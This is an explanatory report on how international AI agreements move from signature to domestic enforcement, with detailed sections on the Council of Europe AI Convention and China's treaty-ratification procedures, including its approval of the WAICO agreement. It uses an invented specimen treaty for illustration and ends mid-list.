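# How China, the EU and other major states approve AI agreements and put them into domestic law

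## What must happen between signing an AI agreement and enforcing it

An international AI agreement commits governments, and sometimes companies, to common rules or aims for building and using AI systems. Most so far are summit declarations, but at least two are treaties. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened its AI Convention for signature on 5 September 2024. On 16 July 2026, governments signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO).

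When a government signs a treaty, it usually endorses the text without yet taking on its obligations, and AI developers in its territory have no new duties. Several more steps must follow before a regulator can fine anyone, and different institutions carry them out in different countries. Canada's cabinet can ratify a treaty without a parliamentary vote. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), a body of about 170 members that exercises most of the congress's powers between its annual sessions, decides on important treaties. The order of the steps varies much less, because international law fixes a good part of it.

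| Step | Who acts | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Diplomats and officials | None |
| Signature | A leader, minister or authorised envoy | The state must not defeat the treaty's object and purpose |
| Domestic approval | Parliament, cabinet or both | The government may now ratify |
| Ratification | The government | The state has consented to be bound |
| Entry into force | Nobody: it follows once enough states have ratified | The treaty binds the states that ratified it |
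| Implementing legislation | Parliament and ministries | Companies have duties and officials have powers |
| Enforcement | Regulators and courts | A particular company faces an order or a penalty |

Implementing legislation can also come earlier, and there are good reasons to pass it before ratifying.

### A declaration or a treaty

Negotiators first have to decide whether they want a treaty. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November 2026 is a political commitment instead. Its signatories commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models (the most capable AI models) and to sharing warnings of serious incidents, and the developers among them promise to have ways to shut their models down. The full text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), has no clause on ratification or entry into force. No parliament had to approve it, and a government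 that ignores it breaks no legal duty.

The Paris call is informal enough that its published versions differ in both signatories and wording. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, and describes the statement as open to new endorsements. The Dutch list, published the following day, has nine governments, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The Canadian version calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, while the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) adds verification. Having two versions hardly matters for a declaration, but it would be a serious problem for a treaty, so treaty-makers have a formal step, authentication, to prevent it.

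*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and that China, Google and Meta did not sign. The complaint is fair, but the lack of enforcement power also made the declaration quicker to join. Three more governments joined in full within a day, while the Council of Europe AI Convention has received one ratification in more than two years.

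A text called a declaration can still be a binding treaty. The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which codifies the rules on making treaties, defines a treaty as a written agreement between states that is governed by international law, whatever its title. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the signed minutes of a meeting between the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Qatar and Saudi Arabia were a binding agreement, although Bahrain's minister said he had never meant to make one. Governments that want a non-binding text therefore have to choose its verbs carefully. Nobody is likely to mistake the Paris Call for a treaty, because its signatories include company executives.

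### The specimen agreement

Suppose governments do want binding duties. The specimen agreement is an invented AI treaty, which no government has proposed or signed. It has four duties:

1. Developers notify their government before they train a model above a compute threshold, a set amount of computation.
2. Developers report serious incidents by a deadline.
3. International inspectors may enter data centres.
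4. Exports of advanced chips and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to states outside the agreement need a licence.

Only states are parties, so the first two duties do not yet fall on developers. Each state promises the others that it will make its developers notify and report. Signing does not give a state the powers it needs to carry out these duties or the others. Inspections require someone with the legal power to make a private company admit foreign officials. The licensing duty requires customs officers with grounds to stop a shipment and, for model weights, some way to police file transfers.

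### From signature to entry into force

International law sets few rules for negotiating treaties. Under the Vienna Convention, a conference adopts a text by a two-thirds vote unless the same majority chooses another rule. In practice, states increasingly seek consensus, according to the Council of Europe's *Expression of Consent by States to be Bound by a Treaty* (2001), a survey of how mostly European governments make treaties. Adoption settles only the wording, so voting for a text does not bind a state to it.

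Articles 11 to 14 of the Vienna Convention govern how a state then consents to be bound. Article 11 allows consent by signature, exchange of instruments, ratification, acceptance, approval, accession, or any other means on which the states agree. Under Article 12, signature alone is enough if the treaty says so, if the negotiating states agreed that it would be, or if a state made that intention clear in its envoy's credentials or during the talks. Article 13 lets governments bind themselves by exchanging letters or diplomatic notes, and the Council of Europe's survey cites an estimate that about a third of the treaties registered with the United Nations each year take this form. Article 14 requires ratification when the treaty provides for it, when the negotiators agreed on it, or when a state signed on that condition.

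This choice determines how much say a parliament gets. A binding signature is quicker, and in many countries it avoids a parliamentary vote. The Council of Europe survey notes that this may reduce transparency and debate. Two governments could plausibly set up an AI incident hotline by exchanging letters. The specimen agreement would almost certainly need ratification because it places duties on private companies, and states usually ratify treaties that have high political importance or broad law-making provisions.

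Signing a treaty subject to ratification still has one legal effect. Under Article 18, the signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it does not intend to become a party (quoted in full in Kritsiotis, *The Object and Purpose of a Treaty's Object and Purpose*). A state that has ratified has the same duty until the treaty enters into force, unless entry into force is unduly delayed. The duty is limited, so a signatory of the specimen agreement would not have to collect notifications from developers. But it might well breach Article 18 if it rushed through several years' worth of chip exports to a non-party before the licensing duty began, because that would leave few exports for licensing to control. A signatory can also end its Article 18 duty by making clear that it will not become a party, as Russia did in 2016 with the statute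 of the International Criminal Court, which it had signed in 2000.

In international law, ratification follows domestic approval. The government signs a formal instrument and, for a multilateral treaty, deposits it with the depositary, the official or body that keeps the treaty's records. Newspapers and some constitutions also use "ratification" for the earlier vote in parliament, but that vote does not bind the state, and a government can wait years after it before ratifying. Ratification began as a monarch's confirmation that an envoy had kept within his instructions, and a monarch whose envoy had done so was obliged to ratify. From the end of the eighteenth century, legislatures used the interval after signature to control the executive, and states may now decline to ratify. Acceptance and approval are alternatives to ratification with the same international effect, which governments developed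 after 1945 partly to avoid slow constitutional procedures.

Even after a state ratifies a treaty, it may not yet be bound, because multilateral treaties commonly take effect only after a minimum number of states have ratified them. Some allow states to apply them provisionally in the meantime. Once in force, a treaty binds the state and not just the government that ratified it, so it still applies if that government loses an election.

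### From the state to the company

If the specimen agreement is in force for a state and its parliament then votes down the bill that would have let inspectors into data centres, the state is in breach. Under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention, a party may not invoke its domestic law to justify a failure to perform a treaty. The same rule applies when the state has failed to pass a law it needs to comply.

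Article 46 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state argue that its consent to a treaty was invalid because it violated a domestic rule on who may conclude treaties. The article does not excuse a later failure to perform the treaty. The argument succeeds only if the rule was of fundamental importance and the violation was manifest, meaning evident to any state acting normally and in good faith. Nigeria made this argument about a maritime boundary declaration that its head of state had signed with Cameroon in 1975, saying that its Supreme Military Council had never approved it. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 2002, holding that states have no general duty to keep up with each other's constitutional law.

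Some states, including India and France, never joined the Vienna Convention, but courts treat most of these rules as customary law, which also binds states that have not joined.

How the obligations reach people and companies depends on the domestic legal system. In a dualist system, a treaty changes nothing in domestic law until a statute or regulation gives it effect. In the United Kingdom, the standard example, Parliament passed the Diplomatic Privileges Act 1964 so that courts would apply the immunities in the 1961 treaty on diplomatic relations. In a monist system, a ratified treaty becomes part of domestic law without a further statute. In 1986 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld railway workers' right to strike based on a treaty, the European Social Charter, although no Dutch statute granted that right.

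Monist states, like dualist ones, need implementing legislation for most of the specimen agreement. The Dutch strikers won because the provision had direct effect, meaning it was clear and unconditional enough for a person to rely on it in court. Most of the specimen agreement would fail that test. For example, a duty to notify "the government" doesn't specify which office receives the notice, what it must contain or what happens to a developer who sends nothing, and a court will not impose a fine that the law doesn't provide for. It is prudent to pass the legislation between signature and ratification, because if parliament rejects it then, the state is not yet bound to carry out the agreement.

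Enforcement is then a domestic matter. A regulator with investigators and a budget has to find the developer that did not notify, and a court has to be able to uphold the penalty. The other parties to the treaty have a claim only against the state, not the developer, and only if the state failed to do what it promised.

### The Council of Europe AI Convention

The Council of Europe AI Convention is the furthest advanced of the real treaties that would regulate how people use AI, and it is much looser than the specimen agreement. In the official text (Council of Europe, 2024), almost every duty begins with "Each Party shall". Parties must ensure that activities in the lifecycle of AI systems are consistent with human rights, and must seek to stop people using AI to undermine democratic institutions. They must have measures on transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability.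 People whose rights an AI system significantly affects must be able to get enough information to contest its decisions and have somewhere to complain. Each party also needs a framework for assessing and reducing risks, with testing before first use "where appropriate", and an independent body to oversee compliance. Each party's first report to the others is due within two years.

The usual verb is "adopt or maintain". A state whose existing laws already do the job can ratify without passing anything new.

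That looseness was deliberate. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces it to a 2020 feasibility study. The study offered a framework convention as an option because detailed duties might be premature, more states would join, and rigid rules could obstruct innovation. Stoyanova argues that abstract obligations are not necessarily weaker, because human rights law can supply the detail. That may be right for a human rights court, but it is little help to a regulator who wants to fine a company this year.

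Private companies were the hardest part of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private actors, Article 3(1)(b) lets each party either apply the convention's main chapters or take "other appropriate measures" that fit its object and purpose. A party declares its choice when it signs or ratifies and may change it at any time. The Dutch government's Treaty Database lists the declarations under the convention's name. Norway and the EU chose to apply the chapters, which the EU will do through its 2024 regulation, the AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures. Stoyanova counts the decision to regulate companies only indirectly among the drafting changes that lowered the level of protection.

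The convention has wide exclusions. Under Article 3(2), a party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. It also excludes research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This last exclusion may matter most for frontier AI because it covers much of what a developer does before release, which is when the specimen agreement's first duty would apply.

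The convention is not in force. It enters into force just over three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, have ratified it. The Council of Europe's Secretary General is the depositary, and the organisation's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) records one ratification, by the EU on 15 May 2026. The Dutch database still showed only that ratification in October 2026. It listed 21 signatories: the EU; fifteen Council of Europe members, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine; and five other states, including Canada and Japan.

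Some web pages misreport the status of the Council of Europe's AI treaty. An August 2025 update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) wrongly states that the treaty had reached its ratification threshold and would enter into force on 1 November 2025. It lists the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the states that had ratified, but the United Kingdom and Norway have only signed, and France is not on the list of signatories.

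The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts towards the five required but not towards the three that must come from members. Four more ratifications are needed, including at least three from members. If all four arrived before the end of December 2026, the convention would enter into force by 1 April 2027. Until then, the EU and the other signatories are bound only by the limited duty in Article 18.

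China, India, South Korea and Brazil cannot sign the Council of Europe's AI convention. Signature is open only to Council of Europe members, the EU and outside states that took part in the drafting, and these four did not. To join, they would have to wait for the convention to enter into force and then be invited to accede, which requires the unanimous consent of the parties.

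## China: who decides to sign and ratify

China cannot join the Council of Europe AI Convention for now, but it has approved another AI treaty. On 6 November 2026, the NPC Standing Committee decided to ratify the WAICO agreement, 113 days after China's foreign minister signed it. Most of the approval procedure comes from the NPC Standing Committee's 21-article *中华人民共和国缔结条约程序法* (Law on the Procedure of the Conclusion of Treaties, 1990).

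Under the 1990 law, the State Council, which is China's cabinet, concludes treaties with foreign states. The Standing Committee decides whether to ratify "treaties and important agreements", and the President then ratifies in line with that decision. An agreement that is not considered "important" can therefore bind China without any legislator voting on it.

### Three names for an agreement

China can conclude an agreement in the name of the People's Republic, its government or a single ministry. This choice determines who must approve the Chinese draft, the text that China's negotiators take into the talks.

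The State Council decides on draft agreements in the name of the state or the government. The Foreign Ministry drafts those in the state's name, alone or jointly with another department. For those in the government's name, another department can write the draft and only has to consult the Foreign Ministry. If an agreement covers a specific area of work, the State Council can let the department approve the draft as well.

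A ministry acting in its own name can decide by itself to negotiate and sign an agreement, and it approves its own draft, as long as the subject falls within its powers. The State Council has to decide if the matter is of major importance or involves another department's powers.

Once the State Council has approved a draft, China's negotiators must refer any important change back to it. If the Chinese draft of the specimen agreement allowed inspectors into data centres only by invitation, and the other governments insisted on entry at 48 hours' notice, China's delegation would have to go back to the State Council before agreeing.

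The person who signs an agreement for China normally carries full powers, a document signed by the Premier or the foreign minister that proves the authority to sign. The Premier and the foreign minister do not need this document, and a minister who signs in the name of his or her own ministry usually does not need it either.

### Checks before signature

The 1990 law contains little on how officials should prepare a treaty and nothing on the Communist Party. The State Council addressed both subjects in a decree that took effect on 1 January 2023. Its 36 articles deal mainly with the work of the State Council and its departments, according to China Justice Observer's *Administrative Measures for the Conclusion of Treaties (2022)* (2022).

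Under the decree's most important rule, officials must report a treaty to the Party's Central Committee before China concludes it if the treaty involves vital national interests in fields such as politics, diplomacy, the economy, society or security (Xinhua, *China rolls out regulations on concluding treaties*, 2022). Any serious agreement on frontier AI would probably involve at least one of these. The rule doesn't formally require the Central Committee's consent, but this matters little in practice. The Central Committee has about 200 full members and usually meets once a year. The Politburo exercises its powers between meetings, and a ministry would not go ahead with a treaty that the Politburo opposed.

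The decree also requires legal staff in the departments concerned to review the text before signature. They consult the Ministry of Justice if a clause contradicts Chinese law or China's existing treaty obligations. This review is probably where someone would first record that the specimen agreement's inspections need new legislation.

For multilateral treaties, the State Council must ask the governments of Hong Kong and Macao for comments, through the Foreign Ministry. It need not ask when a treaty is open to parties other than sovereign states and the two regions have the power to sign it themselves. If a treaty concerns diplomacy or defence, or by its nature has to cover all of China, the State Council only notifies the two governments that it will apply to them. This difference would matter for the specimen agreement's fourth duty, because Hong Kong is a separate customs territory and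 a chip-licensing rule that stopped at its border would leave a large loophole. Beijing could argue that such export licensing is a matter of national security and has to cover the whole country, in which case the State Council would only notify Hong Kong.

Local governments cannot conclude treaties unless the constitution, a law or the State Council authorises them. Shanghai may host WAICO, but it could not conclude a treaty with WAICO on its own authority.

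Finally, the decree sets time limits for officials on steps such as opening negotiations, signing, sending a treaty to the State Council for review and asking the Foreign Ministry to prepare the instrument of ratification. A State Council decree cannot impose a deadline on the Standing Committee, which ranks above the State Council, so a treaty can wait indefinitely once it reaches the legislature.

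### Which agreements need a legislative decision

Article 7 of the 1990 law lists six kinds of agreement that the State Council must send to the Standing Committee after signature:

1. political treaties, such as treaties of friendship or peace;
2. treaties on territory and boundaries;
3. treaties on judicial assistance and extradition;
4. agreements with terms that differ from Chinese law;
5. agreements that the parties have decided to make subject to ratification;
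6. other agreements that require ratification.

Some of these categories are easy to apply. Extradition treaties, for example, clearly need ratification, and the Standing Committee ratified two, with Zimbabwe and Suriname, in December 2024 (CGTN, 2024). The sixth category is circular because it requires ratification for any other agreement that needs ratification. In practice, the State Council judges which of those agreements are important enough.

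*Chinese Foreign Relations Law*, a 2017 essay by Cai, a professor at Xiamen University, notes that the State Council has used this discretion to approve many bilateral tax and investment agreements itself. Cai considers them important enough to have needed a Standing Committee decision. The 2022 decree narrows the discretion somewhat by specifying ten types of treaty that must go to the Standing Committee, but the executive chose those types itself, within the limits of the 1990 law.

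Everything else stays inside the government. The law has several routes, and they differ in who decides and who signs the final document.

| Route | Agreements it covers | Who decides after signature | Who signs the instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratification (Article 7) | The six categories | NPC Standing Committee | President, with the foreign minister's countersignature |
| State Council approval (Article 8) | Others for which the State Council or the parties require approval | State Council | Premier or foreign minister |
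| Filing (Article 9) | Agreements that need neither of these decisions | Nobody | No instrument |
| Accession (Article 11) | Multilateral treaties that China joins without having signed | Standing Committee for the six categories, State Council for the rest | Foreign minister |
| Acceptance (Article 12) | Multilateral treaties with an acceptance clause | State Council | Foreign minister |

Under the filing route, departments send the signed agreement to the State Council for its records. If a ministry made the agreement in its own name, it registers the text with the Foreign Ministry instead.

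Acceptance and ratification have the same effect internationally, but under Chinese law the choice between them could change who decides. Article 12 gives acceptance to the State Council and makes no exception for the six categories. Read literally, it lets the State Council join an AI treaty alone if the treaty allows "acceptance" as well as ratification. China seems unlikely to use this route for a major treaty, because the constitution separately reserves important agreements for the Standing Committee, but it might for a treaty of moderate importance.

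### The specimen agreement and a ministry-level accord

The specimen agreement would go to the Standing Committee on at least one ground and probably two. Its text would almost certainly require ratification, which is enough to put it in the fifth category. Its inspection duty probably also puts it in the fourth, because giving foreign officials a right to enter Chinese data centres would be hard to reconcile with Chinese laws on data and state secrets.

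A smaller agreement could bypass the legislature. Suppose China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and its counterpart in Singapore agree to warn each other within 72 hours of learning about any serious AI incident. The Chinese ministry approves its own draft, the minister signs without full powers, and the ministry sends a copy to the Foreign Ministry for registration. The State Council makes no decision on the agreement, and the Standing Committee never sees the text. The agreement could still be a treaty that binds China if its wording showed that both sides intended it to be binding.

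This works only if the accord does not provide for ratification, does not conflict with a Chinese statute, and covers a subject within the ministry's own powers. The last condition is the difficult one, because the Cyberspace Administration regulates generative AI services, the police deal with cybercrime, and the Ministry of Commerce runs export controls. An accord on AI incidents would probably involve another body's powers, and the State Council would then have to decide. That route is still much shorter than a Standing Committee vote, and it is probably the realistic one for technical cooperation on AI.

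Foreign governments that like the speed of this process should also consider how easily China could withdraw. Under Article 19, China withdraws from an agreement by the same procedure it used to make it, so a ministry that could enter an accord without anyone's permission could presumably leave it the same way.

These rules do not apply to purely political declarations. The 1990 law covers only treaties, agreements and other documents of that nature, so it did not apply when China joined the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in 2023.

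### How China approved the WAICO agreement

China's top leaders proposed WAICO. Premier Li Qiang announced the proposal at a Shanghai conference on 26 July 2025, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). Xi Jinping proposed it again that autumn to the leaders of the Asia-Pacific economies in Gyeongju, South Korea, TechInformed reported.

Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the WAICO agreement for the Chinese government on 16 July 2026. Wang also sits on the Politburo, the Party body that acts for the Central Committee. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, headquartered in Shanghai, that is to promote cooperation on AI and its global governance. Representatives of 29 countries signed that day, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan.

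Eight more countries followed on 30 and 31 July: Dominica, Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia and Tanzania. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes these eight as acceding, which would mean they had already consented to be bound, but Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that they signed. China now counts 38 founding members, which fits if the earlier 29 did not include China itself.

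The first public sign of China's approval procedure came on 22 October, 98 days after the signing ceremony, when the Council of Chairpersons put the State Council's request for ratification on the proposed agenda for the Standing Committee session of 2 to 6 November, according to Xinhua's *赵乐际主持召开十四届全国人大常委会第七十四次委员长会议* (2026). The Council consists of the Standing Committee's chairman, vice-chairpersons and secretary-general. It decides whether a State Council bill goes on the agenda, under the *Rules of Procedure of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress* (2022). The same rules require the government to submit a bill at least ten days before a session, and the proposed agenda came out eleven days before this one.

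On 2 November, Vice Foreign Minister Hua Chunying explained the request to the full Standing Committee on behalf of the State Council. Xinhua's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议在京举行* (2026) mentions the explanation in one sentence but does not report its content. Such an explanation can be the most informative document in the process. Cai describes a 2017 draft of the treaty regulations that would have required the State Council to explain to legislators why China should join a treaty, what had been difficult in the negotiations and which laws might have to change.

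The rules send every treaty bill to the NPC's Foreign Affairs Committee, which may report back at the same session or a later one. In this case the committee took two days. On 4 November its chairman, Lou Qinjian, reported to the Council of Chairpersons, which reviewed a draft decision and passed it to the full Standing Committee, according to Xinhua's *十四届全国人大常委会举行第七十五次委员长会议* (2026).

The Standing Committee voted on the morning of 6 November. A bill needs the support of a majority of all the committee's members, including those who are absent. Xinhua's *十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议在京闭幕* (2026) reports that 154 members attended and that the decision passed, but gives no count of votes for and against. The decision is a single sentence, which Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026) reproduces. It ratifies the agreement that "the representative of the Government of the People's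 Republic of China" signed in Shanghai. It does not cite a category under Article 7, but its wording suggests that an agreement signed for the government, rather than for the state, can still go to the legislature.

Legislators therefore had the bill before them for five days, in a session that also dealt with ten legislative bills. Legislative bills often move more slowly. The law on Antarctic activities, which the Standing Committee passed the same morning, was on its third draft. The treaty first appeared on an agenda 98 days into the 113 days between signature and approval, and most of any real work the Chinese state did on the text after July took place in those 98 days.

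The Chinese word *pizhun* means both the legislature's decision and the international act of ratification. The vote of 6 November was the domestic approval. The President still has to sign an instrument of ratification, which the foreign minister countersigns and the Foreign Ministry deposits. Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) lists six presidential orders that Xi signed after the session to promulgate the new laws and a personnel change. None concerned the treaty, because ratification requires an instrument rather than an order.

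Three days later, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China had been the first to approve the agreement (曹 and 孙, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). Guo presented this as proof of China's commitment as initiator and host. The agreement's final clauses determine how many of the other 37 governments must ratify it before it enters into force, but official accounts of the signing and the vote do not include those clauses. They should become public soon, because the 1990 law requires the Standing Committee to publish the treaties it approves in its bulletin.

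The WAICO agreement was easy for China to approve. China proposed the organisation, will host it and presents it as a way to cooperate with developing countries. The official descriptions do not suggest that the agreement requires Chinese developers to report anything or allows foreign inspectors on site. The specimen agreement would do both, so WAICO's 113 days are a poor guide to how long China would take to approve it.

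### Treaties China signed and never ratified

The WAICO vote fits a common view that legislative approval in China is a formality. A member who voted no on 6 November would have been voting against a proposal Xi had personally made to other heads of government a year earlier. The Standing Committee is not publicly known to have ever voted down a treaty, and its rules of procedure commit it to upholding the Party's leadership.

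Cai also supports this view, calling the State Council the dominant player in Chinese foreign relations and finding the NPC's real role far smaller than the constitution implies. Cai adds that the Party controls the legislature, the executive and the courts. From October 1987 to December 1990, China concluded and ratified treaties with no law on the procedure in force. In 2007 President Hu Jintao signed two treaties for China although, on Cai's reading, the constitution gave the President no power to do so. Cai also argues that the State Council departed from the 1990 law when it took the 1984 declaration on Hong Kong to the full NPC instead of its Standing Committee. This example is weaker than the others because the law did not exist in 1984.

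China does not ratify everything it signs, though, so approval is more than a formality. It signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty on 24 September 1996 and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights on 5 October 1998, but has ratified neither.

The covenant protects fair trial, free expression and freedom of association, among other rights. Chinese officials have said for years that they are preparing to ratify it and must first bring domestic law into line. As far as is publicly known, the State Council has never asked the Standing Committee to approve it. China signed the companion covenant on economic, social and cultural rights in 1997, and the Standing Committee approved its ratification in 2001, with a statement that China would apply the right to form trade unions consistently with its own law. The same institutions handled both covenants under the same statute,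 so procedure cannot explain the different outcomes. The more likely explanation is that a statement about unions was enough to address the conflict between that covenant and Chinese law, while the other covenant would have needed exceptions for much of its content.

The test ban treaty got further. By the early 2000s Chinese officials were saying that the government had submitted it to the NPC, and it has been there ever since. The delay probably reflects the wishes of the Party's leaders rather than resistance from the legislature. The Council of Chairpersons controls the agenda, and its chairman, Zhao Leji, sits on the Politburo Standing Committee, as earlier chairmen usually did. If the Party's leaders wanted a vote on the treaty, they could have one at the next session. This is an inference from who holds which office, because outsiders cannot see the deliberations. The usual explanation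 for the delay is that China is waiting for the United States, which signed on the same day and has not ratified either.

On this evidence the vote is close to a formality, but ratification as a whole is not. The Party leadership and the State Council make the main decisions before the vote. They decide whether to sign a treaty and later decide, separately, whether to let it go to a vote. Circumstances can change between the two decisions, and the leadership may sign some treaties before it has decided whether to ratify them. The legislature's formal powers leave some room for members to raise doubts. Its leaders can propose postponing a vote if members raise important questions, and the government can withdraw a bill before the vote. A treaty that faces serious doubts is more likely to be postponed, withdrawn or kept off the agenda than voted down.

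A Chinese signature would therefore give governments negotiating the specimen agreement with China weaker evidence of ratification than it appears to, and even submission to the NPC would not guarantee ratification. A place on a session's agenda is a much better sign, though in WAICO's case it came only fifteen days before approval.

The test ban treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states, including China and the United States, have ratified it, so each of the two loses little by holding back while the other has not ratified. An AI treaty that could not take effect until every leading AI power had ratified it would give Beijing the same reason to leave it off the agenda.

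## China: how a treaty takes effect in domestic law

A treaty binds China as a state once China has ratified it and it has entered into force. Its effect in domestic law is much less clear. The constitution names the bodies that conclude and ratify treaties, but has no rule on whether a ratified treaty is part of domestic law, or on which prevails if a treaty and a statute conflict.

The National People's Congress's *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023) ranks the country's legal instruments but leaves out treaties. The constitution comes first, then laws, then State Council regulations, with local regulations and ministry rules below them. Chinese scholars had complained about this for years before the legislature revised the law in March 2023, so the omission was probably deliberate.

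For decades, clauses in individual statutes instead gave treaties domestic effect. Under a typical clause, the treaty applies where it differs from the statute, except for provisions that China has excluded by a reservation. The broadest clause, in a civil law statute of 1986, covered civil relations with a foreign element. It lapsed in 2021, when the new Civil Code replaced that statute without including a similar clause. Public law has had fewer such clauses. *China and Global Environmental Governance* (2021), a chapter on how China handles environmental treaties, counts 27 national environmental laws, only two of which specified what happens if they conflict with a treaty.

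An AI treaty would therefore have no automatic priority over laws such as China's Data Security Law. The legislature could give it priority by including a clause to that effect in China's planned AI legislation.

### Articles 30 and 31 of the Foreign Relations Law

The National People's Congress's *Law on Foreign Relations of the People's Republic of China*, in force since 1 July 2023, contains the first general rules on how treaties take effect in domestic law. Article 30 requires the state to perform its treaties in good faith and provides that they "shall not contravene the Constitution". Under Article 31, the state takes "due measures to implement and apply" its treaties but must not undermine sovereignty, national security or public interests in doing so.

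Neither article establishes whether treaties override ordinary statutes, the laws they are most likely to conflict with. Article 31 also does not specify which measures must be taken, by whom or by when. A developer could not tell from Article 31 whether a ratified AI treaty required the company to do anything.

The security proviso could matter a lot for the specimen agreement, because Chinese officials could plausibly argue that foreign inspectors in a data centre threaten national security. Even if that argument succeeded under Chinese law, the other parties could still hold China in breach under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which China joined in 1997.

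*关于对外关系法草案合宪性涉宪性问题的研究意见* (Research Opinion on Constitutional Issues in the Draft Foreign Relations Law, 2024), from the constitution office that advises the NPC Standing Committee, reads Article 30 narrowly, as a rule about treaties China is preparing to conclude. Officials already check these treaties for constitutional problems, and the new clause gives the check a basis in statute. The office reports that nobody has yet found a conflict with the constitution in more than 500 multilateral conventions and 20,000 bilateral treaties since 1949. This means that either officials fix every problem at the drafting stage or the check is not very demanding.

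Mo Jihong, a constitutional scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, argues in *The Law on Foreign Relations ... and New Developments in the Constitutional Review System* (2025) that the article also brings treaties within the Standing Committee's power of constitutional review. The committee could then test a treaty against the constitution's principles and spirit as well as its wording. In practice, the committee would often be reviewing a treaty it had already approved, and it seems unlikely to reverse itself. Review might matter more for ministry-level accords, which the committee never sees beforehand.

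In an earlier article, *论涉外法治的底层逻辑* (On the Underlying Logic of Foreign-Related Rule of Law, 2024), Mo goes further and concludes that a treaty contrary to the constitution does not bind China. This is too strong as a statement of international law. Article 46 of the Vienna Convention covers only rules on who may conclude treaties, so a rule on what treaties may contain probably falls outside it.

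### Direct application by courts

China gives effect to treaties in three ways: courts apply the text directly, the legislature passes or amends a law, or the State Council and its ministries issue regulations. The three ways differ in the penalties they allow. The Legislation Law reserves some matters for laws, and the Administrative Penalties Law limits the penalties that regulations and ministry rules can create.

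| Method | Who acts | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct application | Courts | Settle a private dispute under the treaty's terms | Punish a company for breaching the treaty |
| Law | NPC or its Standing Committee | Create crimes, prison terms and any other penalty | Contravene the constitution |
| State Council regulation | State Council | Create duties, fines and closure orders | Create crimes or detention |
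| Ministry rule | One or more ministries | Add detail, warnings and small fines | Add duties without a basis in a law or State Council instrument |

Chinese courts apply treaties mainly in civil and commercial cases with a foreign element, such as a foreign party or events abroad. China Justice Observer lists international trade, shipping, air transport, intellectual property and environmental protection among the fields these cases cover.

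The current rules come from an interpretation by the Supreme People's Court (2023), in force since 1 January 2024. Courts follow the treaty clauses that remain in four statutes on shipping, maritime traffic safety, aviation and negotiable instruments (such as cheques). In other foreign-related civil and commercial cases, judges apply the same clauses by analogy, so the treaty prevails over a different Chinese rule unless China has made a reservation. This restores much of what the Civil Code dropped. The one broad exception, which echoes Article 31, is that a court must not apply a treaty if doing so would harm China's sovereignty, security or public interest.

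The interpretation also gives some effect to treaties that do not bind China. If the parties to a contract refer to such a treaty, the court may use its content to determine their rights and obligations, provided that this does not break a mandatory Chinese rule or harm the same public interests. For example, a Chinese AI developer and a hospital in Singapore could agree to follow the incident-reporting deadline in a treaty China had never ratified, and a Chinese court could hold the developer to it.

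Direct application could take an AI treaty little further than that, because a court could not fine developers on the basis of promises between governments. The Supreme People's Court recognised a similar limit in an earlier interpretation. National Law Review's *The People's Supreme Court of China Issues Judicial Interpretation to Define Foreign-Related Civil Relationships* explains that the court did not give priority to intellectual property treaties that China had converted into domestic law or still needed to convert. These treaties commonly set minimum standards and leave each state to write its own rules, as an AI treaty probably would.

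Treaties have a weaker role in administrative cases, where a company challenges an official decision. A 2002 Supreme People's Court rule on international trade cases requires judges who find two or more reasonable readings of a Chinese provision to choose the one that fits China's treaties. This does not help when there is no Chinese provision to interpret.

### When China needs a new law

China relied heavily on legislation when it joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001. According to the constitution office, the legislature systematically revised its statutes on foreign investment and intellectual property, and officials reviewed existing laws and regulations on a large scale to bring them into line. The government later put the total at 2,300 laws, regulations and ministry rules at the central level alone.

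Article 11 of the Legislation Law lists the matters that only a law may govern. The entries most relevant to an AI treaty are:

- crimes and their punishments;
- penalties and compulsory measures that restrict personal freedom;
- expropriation and requisition of property that the state does not own;
- the basic customs and foreign-trade systems;
- matters concerning state sovereignty.

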